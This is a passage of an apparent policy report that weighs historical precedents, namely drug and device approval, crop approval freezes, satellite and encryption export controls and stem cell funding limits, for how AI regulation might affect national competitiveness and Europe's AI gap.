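A cement works has to stay near its customers, while a software company can serve them from almost anywhere. If AI developers resemble the mobile industries that Ederington and colleagues studied, they should respond to regulation much more than the average factory did. But AI is not entirely mobile, because data centres are expensive to build and need a lot of electricity, and researchers tend to gather in a few cities.

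Dechezleprêtre and Sato also point out in the 2014 brief that limits on car exhaust affect domestic and foreign carmakers equally, whereas limits on factory smoke affect only the factories in that country. Most of the AI Act works like an exhaust limit, so a developer that moves to Texas must still comply if it keeps its European customers. Restrictions on training or on building data centres are more like limits on factory smoke, and a developer could avoid them by training its models abroad. The pollution haven hypothesis is therefore a more serious concern for rules on how developers build AI than for rules on what they sell.

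Several of the environmental studies also found that productivity losses faded within two to five years. That is a short time for a steelworks but may be too long for AI developers. David Sacks put the whole American lead in AI at six to nine months. If a rule slowed a laboratory's progress by 4.8 percent for one year, the same as the fall in productivity under the Clean Air Act, the laboratory would end the year about two and a half weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, which is 6 to 10 percent of that lead. Research may not slow as much as factory output does, but a temporary effect that would be minor in steel could still matter in AI.

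A small average effect is even less informative when one or two developers determine who leads. If twenty laboratories lose an average of 1 percent of a year's progress and the loss is spread evenly, each falls about four days behind. If one laboratory bears the whole loss, it falls 73 days behind. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the country could lose more than two months of its lead if the affected laboratory was far ahead of the others.

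According to the OECD's *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, which draws on ten years of research, environmental rules hurt the least productive firms in polluting industries and benefit more productive ones. If AI rules worked the same way, they would affect the best laboratories least. But a rule that spares today's leaders might still hold back a small laboratory that would have overtaken them, as OpenAI once overtook Google.

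Porter's argument is harder to apply to AI. A government can measure carbon emissions, put a price on them and raise the price gradually while watching how companies respond. It has no similar unit for the harm an AI model might do, so it can't easily tell whether a rule is too weak to change behaviour or so strict that companies give up. The paint factory could also save solvent, whereas a safety test repays a developer only if it leads to a model that customers value more. Testing could do that, for example by making models more reliable, but Meyers and de Streel find very little research on whether the Porter hypothesis applies to digital rules. The shift towards data-saving AI patents after GDPR suggests that a digital rule can change what companies invent, but it is still unknown whether such inventions could repay the cost of an AI rule.

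## Approval before sale: medicines, medical devices and modified crops

Most factories in the environmental studies could keep selling while they adapted to a new rule, but a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Medicines, medical devices and genetically modified crops are therefore the closest precedents for licensing AI models, or for requiring developers to test them before release, as China does for models that the public uses. Approval rules in these industries have reduced the number of new products, yet the American drug industry came to lead the world under some of the strictest approval rules.

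### The 1962 drug amendments

From 1938, American companies had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. In 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the agency's deadline for rejecting an application. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

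Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted "new chemical entities", drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, in which companies launch more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors grow, and fewer when many drugs are already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

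A fall in new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if worthless drugs had fooled many buyers before 1962, their sales should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them. But new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had the same average market share four years after launch as after one year. Hospitals, whose expert committees should have been harder to fool, roughly doubled the share of their spending that went to these drugs. Peltzman concluded that the amendments left patients worse off by $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

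This conclusion depends on the assumption that four years of use reveals whether a drug works. It often doesn't, because many patients would recover without the drug, which is why researchers run controlled trials. Peltzman's estimate also left out any gain in safety. The fall in the number of new drugs is better established than the loss to patients.

### The drug lag

Britain was a natural comparison for the United States because it began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Drugs that reached both countries at different times were about twice as likely to reach Britain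 first. The American delay became known as the "drug lag".

According to Time's *The Drug Lag*, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt admitted there was a lag but denied that Americans had gone without any significant breakthrough. The gap lasted for decades. *The drug lag*, a study of 1977 to 1987, found an average American delay of 1.9 years in both halves of that period, long after Britain had tightened its own rules. *The drug lag issue*, a review of the research, also found long delays in Sweden and Norway, and the shortest delays in Britain and West Germany.

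The drug lag measures which medicines patients could buy, not how well a country's companies were doing. A Swiss company needed FDA approval to sell in the United States, just as an American one did. American companies could sell elsewhere while they waited, and after 1962 they introduced a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before the United States, or only there.

### Would the numbers have fallen anyway?

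The FDA first told its critics that the decline was an illusion, because the number of important new drugs had held steady. It later said the decline was real but worldwide, because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Others thought thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found little support for the claim that the decline in new drugs was limited to marginal ones. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20 percent of American prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 accounted for only 5.5 percent. The average new drug sold more than before, but not enough to make up for the fall in numbers.

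To separate the effect of the law from a worldwide decline, they compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation:

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, this measure of productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened without the amendments, the law roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug. After further tests, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman was therefore right that the law had a large effect but probably wrong to blame it for the entire decline.

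The comparison could still understate the effect, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and bore some of the cost of American rules. The British figures before 1962 cover only two years, so the starting point is uncertain. The last row of the table offers some evidence that approval rules matter. After Britain started requiring proof of efficacy in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, compared with about a quarter in the United States.

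### Strict approval and strong companies

Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of the three economists behind that comparison, later argued that strict approval had helped British companies. Drawing on his 1994 account, Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues report in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*, a history of the industry, that the number of new drugs launched in Britain fell sharply after 1971 and several small, weak companies left the market. The strongest companies stopped developing minor products for British patients and turned to more ambitious drugs they could sell worldwide.

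France approved drugs much more easily. In Thomas's account, it also protected its companies, so they could survive on minor products sold at home and never became major competitors abroad. The mechanism is plausible. If a clinical trial costs as much for a slight variation on an old drug as for a real advance, only the advance is likely to repay it, but protected companies don't need to pursue advances to survive.

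Japan is an even clearer example of protection. Until 1967, Japanese companies could sell a drug without running new trials if it was approved abroad and listed in an accepted official pharmacopoeia, while foreign companies could not apply for approval. Japanese companies therefore concentrated on licensing foreign drugs, and for decades very few of them competed internationally.

But Britain and France differed in other ways too. Britain allowed higher profits to companies that did research there and exported, and its medical schools were more closely involved in science. In Japan and Italy, companies could not patent a drug itself until the late 1970s, so they had little reason to invent one. Strict approval may have strengthened British companies, but Germany is the main problem for Thomas's argument, because its companies were among the world's leaders even though its approval rules were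 historically much looser than Britain's.

The same caution applies to the United States. Cockburn and colleagues credit American dominance to several policies, including the 1962 amendments. By 1995 the National Institutes of Health, which fund most federal medical research, were spending about as much as all American drug companies combined. The government also enforced strong patents and did not control prices. The Pacific Research Institute (2025), a free-market advocacy group, blames Europe's decline mainly on price controls. If it is right, we can learn little about approval rules from the American lead, except that strict ones did not prevent it.

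The amendments also protected established companies from competition. Until 1984, a company that wanted to sell a cheap copy of an old drug had to run its own extensive trials. In 1980, such copies made up only 2 percent of the American market. The extra profit gave companies more reason to invest in research, but patients paid higher prices. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. An approval rule can leave a nation's industry strong while making it harder for new companies to enter.

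The answer also depends on the period studied. An older National Academies chapter, *Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage*, examined the causes of the American industry's "relative decline". By the end of the century, researchers were explaining the industry's dominance, though the basic law had not changed.

### Why the first medical device waits longest

A company that invents a new kind of medical device has to find out what evidence the FDA will accept, and its competitors can learn from the answer. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process than later ones. These figures imply a wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for its followers. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for the first company.

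Suppose a company applies for approval two years before its nearest competitor. If both waited equally long for approval, the first company would have the market to itself for 24 months, but with the waits Stern found, it would have about 17. Stern roughly estimates that the delay also adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Being first is still worthwhile, according to Stern (2013), but the reward is smaller than it would be for a drug.

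Stern also found that small companies were less likely to go first with a new kind of device. This fits the explanation that they can't afford a long and uncertain wait for approval, though they may also lack the staff or contacts to develop such a device. If the wait is part of the reason, the approval process discourages some of the companies most likely to challenge an established leader.

Approval times fell once the FDA published clear guidelines but had little to do with how new the technology was, so novelty does not seem to cause the delay. An earlier version of the study, Stern (2014), which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, estimated the reduction at about 40 percent. The agency could therefore remove much of the disadvantage by explaining what evidence it wanted, without requiring less of it.

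Lower requirements also seem to encourage innovation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared device types for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with those for which it had not. Innovation rose in the first group, especially among small and inexperienced companies, and serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly. However, the FDA presumably relaxed its rules where it expected little danger, so the result may not apply to riskier devices.

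#### Did faster approval help Europe?

Europe used to approve medical devices much faster than the United States. In *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of more than 200 companies, respondents reported an average of 54 months from first contacting the FDA to approval for a higher-risk device, compared with 11 months in Europe. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate such delays, but even half the reported gap would be nearly two years.

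American companies still remained the world's largest device makers. They could sell in Europe while they waited for FDA approval, so fast European approval helped them as well as their European competitors. Fast approval also gave European patients earlier access to new devices, but exposed them to some of the risk of being the first to use them.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. Until recently, the claim that these rules reduce innovation rested mostly on companies' reports about themselves, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the evidence. The review describes a 2026 economic model in which longer approval uses up part of a device's patent term. In that model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at the EU market by about 13 percent. Nobody has tried this policy, but the prediction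 suggests that governments could keep a demanding test and compensate companies for the time it takes.

### Europe's freeze on modified crops

The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law prohibited approvals. National governments had to vote on applications, and in 1999 several announced that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules for labelling and tracing modified food. A company could therefore meet every written requirement and still get no decision. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay.

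Applications to run field trials in the EU fell by more than half after 1998. The freeze probably contributed, since a company has little reason to test a crop it may never be able to sell. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda, who found that businesses suspend further investment when decisions on modified crops take longer than six years. In a study of new food ingredients, by contrast, approval in 12 to 18 months still left companies with an average return of about 21 percent, within their usual target of 15 to 25 percent.

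The best-known departure came in January 2012, when the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina and stop developing crops solely for the European market. BASF had waited more than thirteen years for approval to grow Amflora, a modified potato, and received it in 2010. But the company mainly blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, and the freeze had ended almost eight years before the announcement.

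#### The law or the customers?

Consumer opposition would have hurt the industry even without the freeze. British supermarkets began selling a paste made from modified tomatoes in 1996, and it was popular at first. They withdrew it in 1999, while it was still legal to sell, because shoppers had turned against modified food.

Other buyers had fewer objections. European farmers went on importing modified soybeans to feed their animals, and shoppers rarely knew, because the meat did not need a label. Spanish farmers kept planting an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved before the freeze. Amflora was meant to supply starch for products such as paper, so its sales depended less on shoppers than those of a modified tomato did. In these markets, slow approval could block sales to willing buyers.

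The effects of regulation and public opposition are hard to separate completely because governments blocked applications partly in response to that opposition, which also reduced demand directly. The freeze is good evidence that indefinite delay discourages research, but the law does not explain all of Europe's weakness in modified crops. An AI developer facing a hostile public could have the same problem, and looser rules might make it worse if they led to an accident.

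### Criteria, speed and the home market

Predictable criteria mattered in all three industries. After 1962, drug companies knew they would need controlled trials, so they could plan for the expense. Makers of new devices often did not know what the FDA wanted, and crop developers had no criteria that would guarantee a decision. AI is closer to devices than to drugs in this respect, because there is no established trial for a model with a new and dangerous ability. The first developer to build such a model might have to wait while the regulator devised a test, and its competitors could then prepare for that test.

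Speed matters most for products that sell for only a short time, as AI models do. The FDA's average approval time rose from about 7 months before 1962 to 27 months after 1966, according to rough figures used by Grabowski and colleagues. A drug can sell for a decade or more, so its maker could survive such a wait, but few AI models remain competitive for 27 months. Even the 7.2 months Stern found would be about as long as the entire American lead, by David Sacks's estimate.

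Regulators can sometimes decide faster without lowering their standards. Chandra, Kao and colleagues studied an FDA programme for promising new treatments and found that it shortened clinical development by 23 percent with no effect on the drugs' safety after approval. Less experienced companies benefited most. But the programme covered selected drugs, and the FDA might not be able to give every application the same attention.

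A large home market made strict approval easier for American companies to bear. Foreign competitors went through the same process because the United States was too profitable to ignore, and a company that won approval could earn enough to pay for its trials. Britain had a much smaller market, but its strongest companies made up for this by developing drugs for export. European crop developers were worse off, because they might win approval and still find few buyers at home. An American licensing rule for AI would resemble the drug law only if it covered every AI product sold in the country, wherever the developer was based, just as a limit on car exhaust covers every car sold.

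A drug company earns nothing from a new drug until it can sell it, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code and help with research on the next one. Approval before sale would therefore delay a developer's revenue more than its technical progress, unless the developer needed that revenue to pay for research. Requiring approval before training or internal use would remove this advantage and could reduce a country's lead much more.

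## Limits imposed for security or ethics: satellites, encryption and stem cells

American limits on satellites, encryption and stem cells applied mostly to Americans, unlike American drug law, which also bound foreign companies. This left foreign rivals free to take the business, which is the situation the competitiveness argument warns about. The United States led in all three fields when the limits began to have an effect, but it lost much less of its lead in some than in others.

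### Satellites under arms-export rules

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and from its competitor Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation without a licence. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led the Chinese to the true cause, and members of Congress feared that the same knowledge would improve China's missiles. The Commerce Department had handled commercial satellites and their parts under lighter rules since 1996. From March 1999, Congress put them back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons.

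An American manufacturer now needed the State Department's approval before discussing technical details with a foreign customer, even one in Britain or Canada. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives the fullest account of the effects, drawing on 202 responses to a compulsory survey of the space industry. Officials refused only about 1 percent of licence applications, and companies lost sales mainly because of delay. The average wait for approval of a technical agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006.

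ITAR also covered foreign satellites that contained American parts. In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly built without American parts, that customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*.

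#### How much market share did American companies lose?

Industry groups published the most alarming figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* describes a study by the Satellite Industry Association and a research firm, funded by a California state agency, which found that the American share had fallen from its usual 75 percent to 45 percent in 2000. *Issue Number One* (2012) quotes another trade association's figures, which show a fall to 25 percent by 2005. All three of the Air Force Research Laboratory's measures fell less steeply than that.

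| What was counted | American share before | American share after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) | Issue Number One |
| Commercial satellites | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) | The Space Review |
| Commercial satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) | Los Angeles Times |
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
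| Communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| The same, in geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |

The loss was therefore anywhere from 10 to 50 percentage points. The estimates vary partly because American companies built large batches of small satellites for low orbits in the late 1990s, which raised their share before the rule changed. The last row excludes those batches and counts only the large, expensive satellites in high orbits, which the Air Force Research Laboratory considered a better guide to competitiveness.

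Hoffner (2020) objects to the whole comparison in a CSIS commentary, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*. Statisticians record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually several years after the order. Many satellites in the "before" figures were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. Figures for new orders avoid this problem. California's manufacturers won 16 orders for geostationary satellites in 1998 and 13 in 2000, while European manufacturers' orders rose from 6 to 16. That looks like a quick response to the rule, but a handful of contracts could have produced it because the numbers are so small.

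The State Department attributed the decline to stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, not only to regulation. Hoffner adds the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. European governments had also invested directly in their manufacturers. But some customers did leave because of the rule. The head of Intelsat, a large satellite operator, said it was prepared to pay a foreign manufacturer slightly more to get the information it needed. The Space Review names Telesat Canada and Arabsat as customers that chose a European manufacturer because of the controls. Nobody has worked out how much of the decline each cause explains.

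#### One percent or seventeen?

Companies in the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of ITAR from 2003 to 2006. That was about 1 percent of American space revenue but, as Hoffner points out, about 17 percent of foreign sales. The industry sold more than 90 percent of its products and services at home, so a rule could seriously damage exports while the industry as a whole prospered. Its workforce grew by 22 percent over those years, and no company reported layoffs due to export controls.

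The $2.35 billion could be too high or too low. The companies wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but the total leaves out contracts they never bid for. The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the survey's average. Issue Number One gives roughly $21 billion as the loss per year, which can't be right, because satellite manufacturers worldwide earned only $12 billion in 2006.

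Compliance cost the smallest category of supplier nearly 8 percent of its foreign sales, compared with about 1 percent for the main contractors. Some small suppliers gave up exporting. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's later survey, *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR, and 128 said that export controls had helped create foreign competitors. One large company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not tell whether the rules covered them.

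#### The recovery

In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the trade specialist William Reinsch said, "This is market share that is permanently lost." According to Hoffner's figures, however, the American share of manufacturing revenue was already returning to its old level by 2009, and it reached 69 percent in 2013, while ITAR still applied. These figures seem to come from the same trade association series that the Air Force Research Laboratory used, which includes government satellites, so part of the rise may reflect American military spending rather than the return of foreign customers.

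By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped its whole line of ITAR-free satellites, Europe's best-known substitute for American technology. State Department investigators found that the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been ITAR-free, because it contained American parts whose suppliers had neglected to get licences.

Congress changed the law in a defence bill for 2013, and commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in November 2014, but sales to China remained illegal. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator had ordered a satellite covered by the American rules since 1999, and China had developed its own model, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The loss of the Chinese market is the most lasting effect of the 1999 law, though the law's purpose was to keep satellite technology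 from China.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could sell encryption of any strength in the United States, but mass-market software for export usually had to use keys no longer than 40 bits.

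A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to find the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, which had 40-bit keys. It took eight days. The version for Americans had 128-bit keys, and finding one the same way would have taken him longer than the age of the universe. Foreign customers such as banks could see that they were getting the weaker version.

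The American government offered to allow longer keys if companies built in "key recovery", a way for investigators to obtain a user's key. This did little to reassure foreign customers, who might want to keep that government out, among others.

#### Forecasts of loss

The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, predicted in the mid-1990s that export controls on encryption could cost the industry $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost to the American economy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was more cautious in 1996, suggesting a few hundred million dollars a year as a plausible minimum.

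The larger forecasts assumed that American companies limited to weak encryption would lose much more than encryption sales. A bank that could not get secure software from an American supplier might buy its whole computer system elsewhere. Foreign encryption was available. In 1999 a team led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

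Yet American companies kept their lead. Foreign customers often added local encryption to American products rather than replacing them. The German company Brokat, for example, sold banks a program that provided strong encryption through an ordinary export browser. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the technology boom ended. The American company VeriSign bought its competitor Thawte, a South African company that had sold secure web servers outside the United States, in a $575 million deal.

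American companies also moved some encryption work abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary and hired two programmers there who had written a widely used free encryption library. RSA could then sell strong encryption developed outside the reach of American law. This let the company avoid much of the harm from the restrictions, although the jobs went to Australia.

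#### The relaxation of 2000

The government relaxed these export controls in stages. It moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996 and then began to allow exports with 56-bit keys. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, although exports to embargoed countries remained banned.

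The forecasts described what would happen if the controls stayed in place, but the government relaxed them just as online commerce was taking off. American software companies dominated the world market in 2000, which could mean either that the industry had exaggerated the danger or that the government had acted in time.

Foreign companies faced some limits too. France restricted the domestic use of strong encryption until 1999, and in December 1998 the United States and 32 other countries agreed on common export limits. These restrictions reduced the advantage foreign companies could gain from the American rules.

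The most lasting harm from the US export limits on encryption was to security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys once required for export, because programmers had never removed them from the software. Americans were among the people at risk, fifteen years after the government had given up the policy.

### Stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Doing so meant destroying embryos, and many Americans objected to using public money for it.

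In August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise. Federal grants could pay for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, which are cultures that keep renewing themselves, but not for creating or studying new ones. Many of the existing lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for medicine. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from their federally funded research. President Obama ended the restriction in March 2009.

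#### A large loss at first

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated what American scientists would have produced without the policy. They identified 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, up to 2007. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but the government had not restricted it. Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how American output changed relative to foreign output in the two fields.

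American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall averaged 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Bush's policy may not have caused the whole decline, since scientists had also faced months of uncertainty about what he would decide.

Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could replace federal money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Collaboration with foreign scientists also helped. The number of joint papers fell in 2001 but not in later years.

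#### No significant loss by 2010

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect on American research in the field. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. US-based scientists had worked on 34 percent of them, compared with 29 percent of other stem cell papers from the same years and 34 percent of papers on RNA interference.

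These findings can be reconciled. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe loss in those years would barely change the total. Vakili and colleagues also counted a paper with authors in two countries for both countries. Almost 30 percent of the American papers had a foreign co-author, so the American share could stay high even if some of the experiments had moved abroad. The United States seems to have fallen several years behind while the field was new and small, then caught up as it grew.

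State governments paid for part of the recovery. They provided $250 million for this research in 2007, roughly ten times what the federal government had spent on it in 2005. From about 2007, the number of papers rose steeply in the states that had started funding early, such as California and Massachusetts, and fell in states that offered nothing. But Furman and colleagues point out that the recovery had begun by 2004, and no state funded research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Donors and foreign partners therefore contributed more to the first years of the recovery, and state money to the growth that followed.

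From 2002 to 2010, American scientists in this field worked with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in countries with restrictive ones. In other stem cell research, the ratio was only 1.5.

The policy did reduce the work it was aimed at. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists' performance in creating new cell lines fell by about 6 percent relative to their performance in the whole field. Work on creating new lines made up less than a tenth of publications. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told one researcher that American reluctance had given them a real chance to make a difference.

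#### Countries with real restrictions

Countries that restricted the research itself, not just one source of funding, did much worse. Vakili and colleagues put ten countries in this group, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. They produced only 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of other stem cell papers. Germany produced 4 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers, half its share of other stem cell research.

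Classifying the countries took some judgement, such as when Furman and colleagues listed Japan among the more permissive ones. Without Japan, the group's shares are about 19 percent and 7 percent, so the gap is proportionally just as large. A more serious problem is that the public in a restrictive country may also object to the research, and scientists there might have avoided it even if it had been legal. The gap therefore probably overstates the laws' effect, but it is far larger than anything in the American data for the whole decade.

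### Why some losses lasted

American stem cell research recovered because scientists could replace federal grants with other money, such as donations. Donations would not have helped in a country that prohibited the experiments themselves. The small sums involved also helped. Harvard's $50 million was about twice what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, but few universities could have replaced federal funding in a field that needed billions.

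Satellite makers needed an export licence regardless of who paid for the satellite, so more funding could not remove the restriction. But the American government accounted for 55 percent of the industry's domestic revenue, and its orders needed no export licence. The companies could therefore lose foreign customers for years and still be in business to win them back.

Foreign substitutes existed in all three fields, but they did not always compete with American products. An operator that bought a European satellite did not need an American one. Banks that bought German encryption, however, often used it with American browsers, so the substitute may even have protected American sales. In stem cell research, the foreign laboratories that might have taken the lead also helped Americans keep working.

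Longer rules did more damage mostly because they gave rivals more time to invest. The satellite rule lasted more than fifteen years. In the five years before 2007, European manufacturers introduced three new satellite platforms (the basic models they adapt for each customer), while American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999. Encryption companies abroad had only a few years between the arrival of online commerce and 2000, when the United States relaxed its rule. But a long rule did not make the damage permanent. American stem cell research recovered while the restriction was still in force, and the American share of satellite revenue apparently did too.

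The rules on satellites and encryption were security controls, which supporters of the competitiveness argument often favour for AI chips as a way to delay a rival. The satellite law was aimed at China but applied to sales everywhere, and 73 percent of the American space industry's exports went to allied countries. Congress therefore imposed a large cost at home, and Hoffner lists how much the law slowed China as a question that still needs research. A company that loses an order while waiting for a licence loses the same amount whether the rule is meant to protect safety or national security. Anyone who cites the satellite case against AI safety rules therefore has to count that cost against export controls too.

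## Why Europe trails in AI and how much its rules explain

Opponents of AI rules cite Europe more often than any other example. The EU has strict privacy rules and the most extensive general law on AI, and its developers are far behind American and Chinese ones. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's envoy for industrial AI said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. Simpler rules and more investment would not necessarily close the same part of the gap.

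### How far behind is Europe?

Europe trails badly at building AI but not at using it. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) compares the EU with the United States on a range of indicators:

| Indicator | EU level as a share of the American level |
|---|---|
| AI chips per person | 5% |
| Private AI investment relative to GDP | at least 5% |
| Large AI models per person | at most 9% |
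| AI patents per person | 16% |
| Share of the world's top AI researchers | 20% |
| AI research papers per person | 79% |
| Use of AI by businesses | 101% |
| Use of generative AI by individuals | 109% |

The figures on use are the least certain, because a company that drafts emails with a chatbot may count the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. But nothing in them suggests that Europeans are going without the technology.

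Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 2 from Europe, one French and one British. Private AI investment that year grew 160 percent in the United States, to $285.9 billion, and 7 percent in Europe, to $20.9 billion, according to the same report. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the EU's share of the world's AI venture capital at 6 percent, against 75 percent for the United States.

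The gap in computing power is equally large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at about 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025, even though Europe produces about a quarter of the world's economic output.

### The case against the rules

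The most influential case that regulation holds Europe back is *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that limits on storing and processing data make it expensive to assemble the large datasets AI developers need. He reported that close to 30 percent of the European "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) founded between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

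A year later, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules and said GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by 20 percent relative to American ones. Demirer and colleagues found a similar increase, though firms' production costs rose far less than their data costs.

In his 2024 report, Draghi blames scarce risk capital, a divided market and weak links between universities and business as well as regulation, and he calls for at least €750 billion of extra investment a year. The report is therefore weak support for the view that rules are the main problem.

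*Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey in which nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, and a third had removed or downgraded features. But 44 percent of small American companies also reported delays, even though the United States has no comparable federal AI law. If both groups answered by the same standard, only about 16 percentage points of the European figure reflect a heavier burden in Europe.

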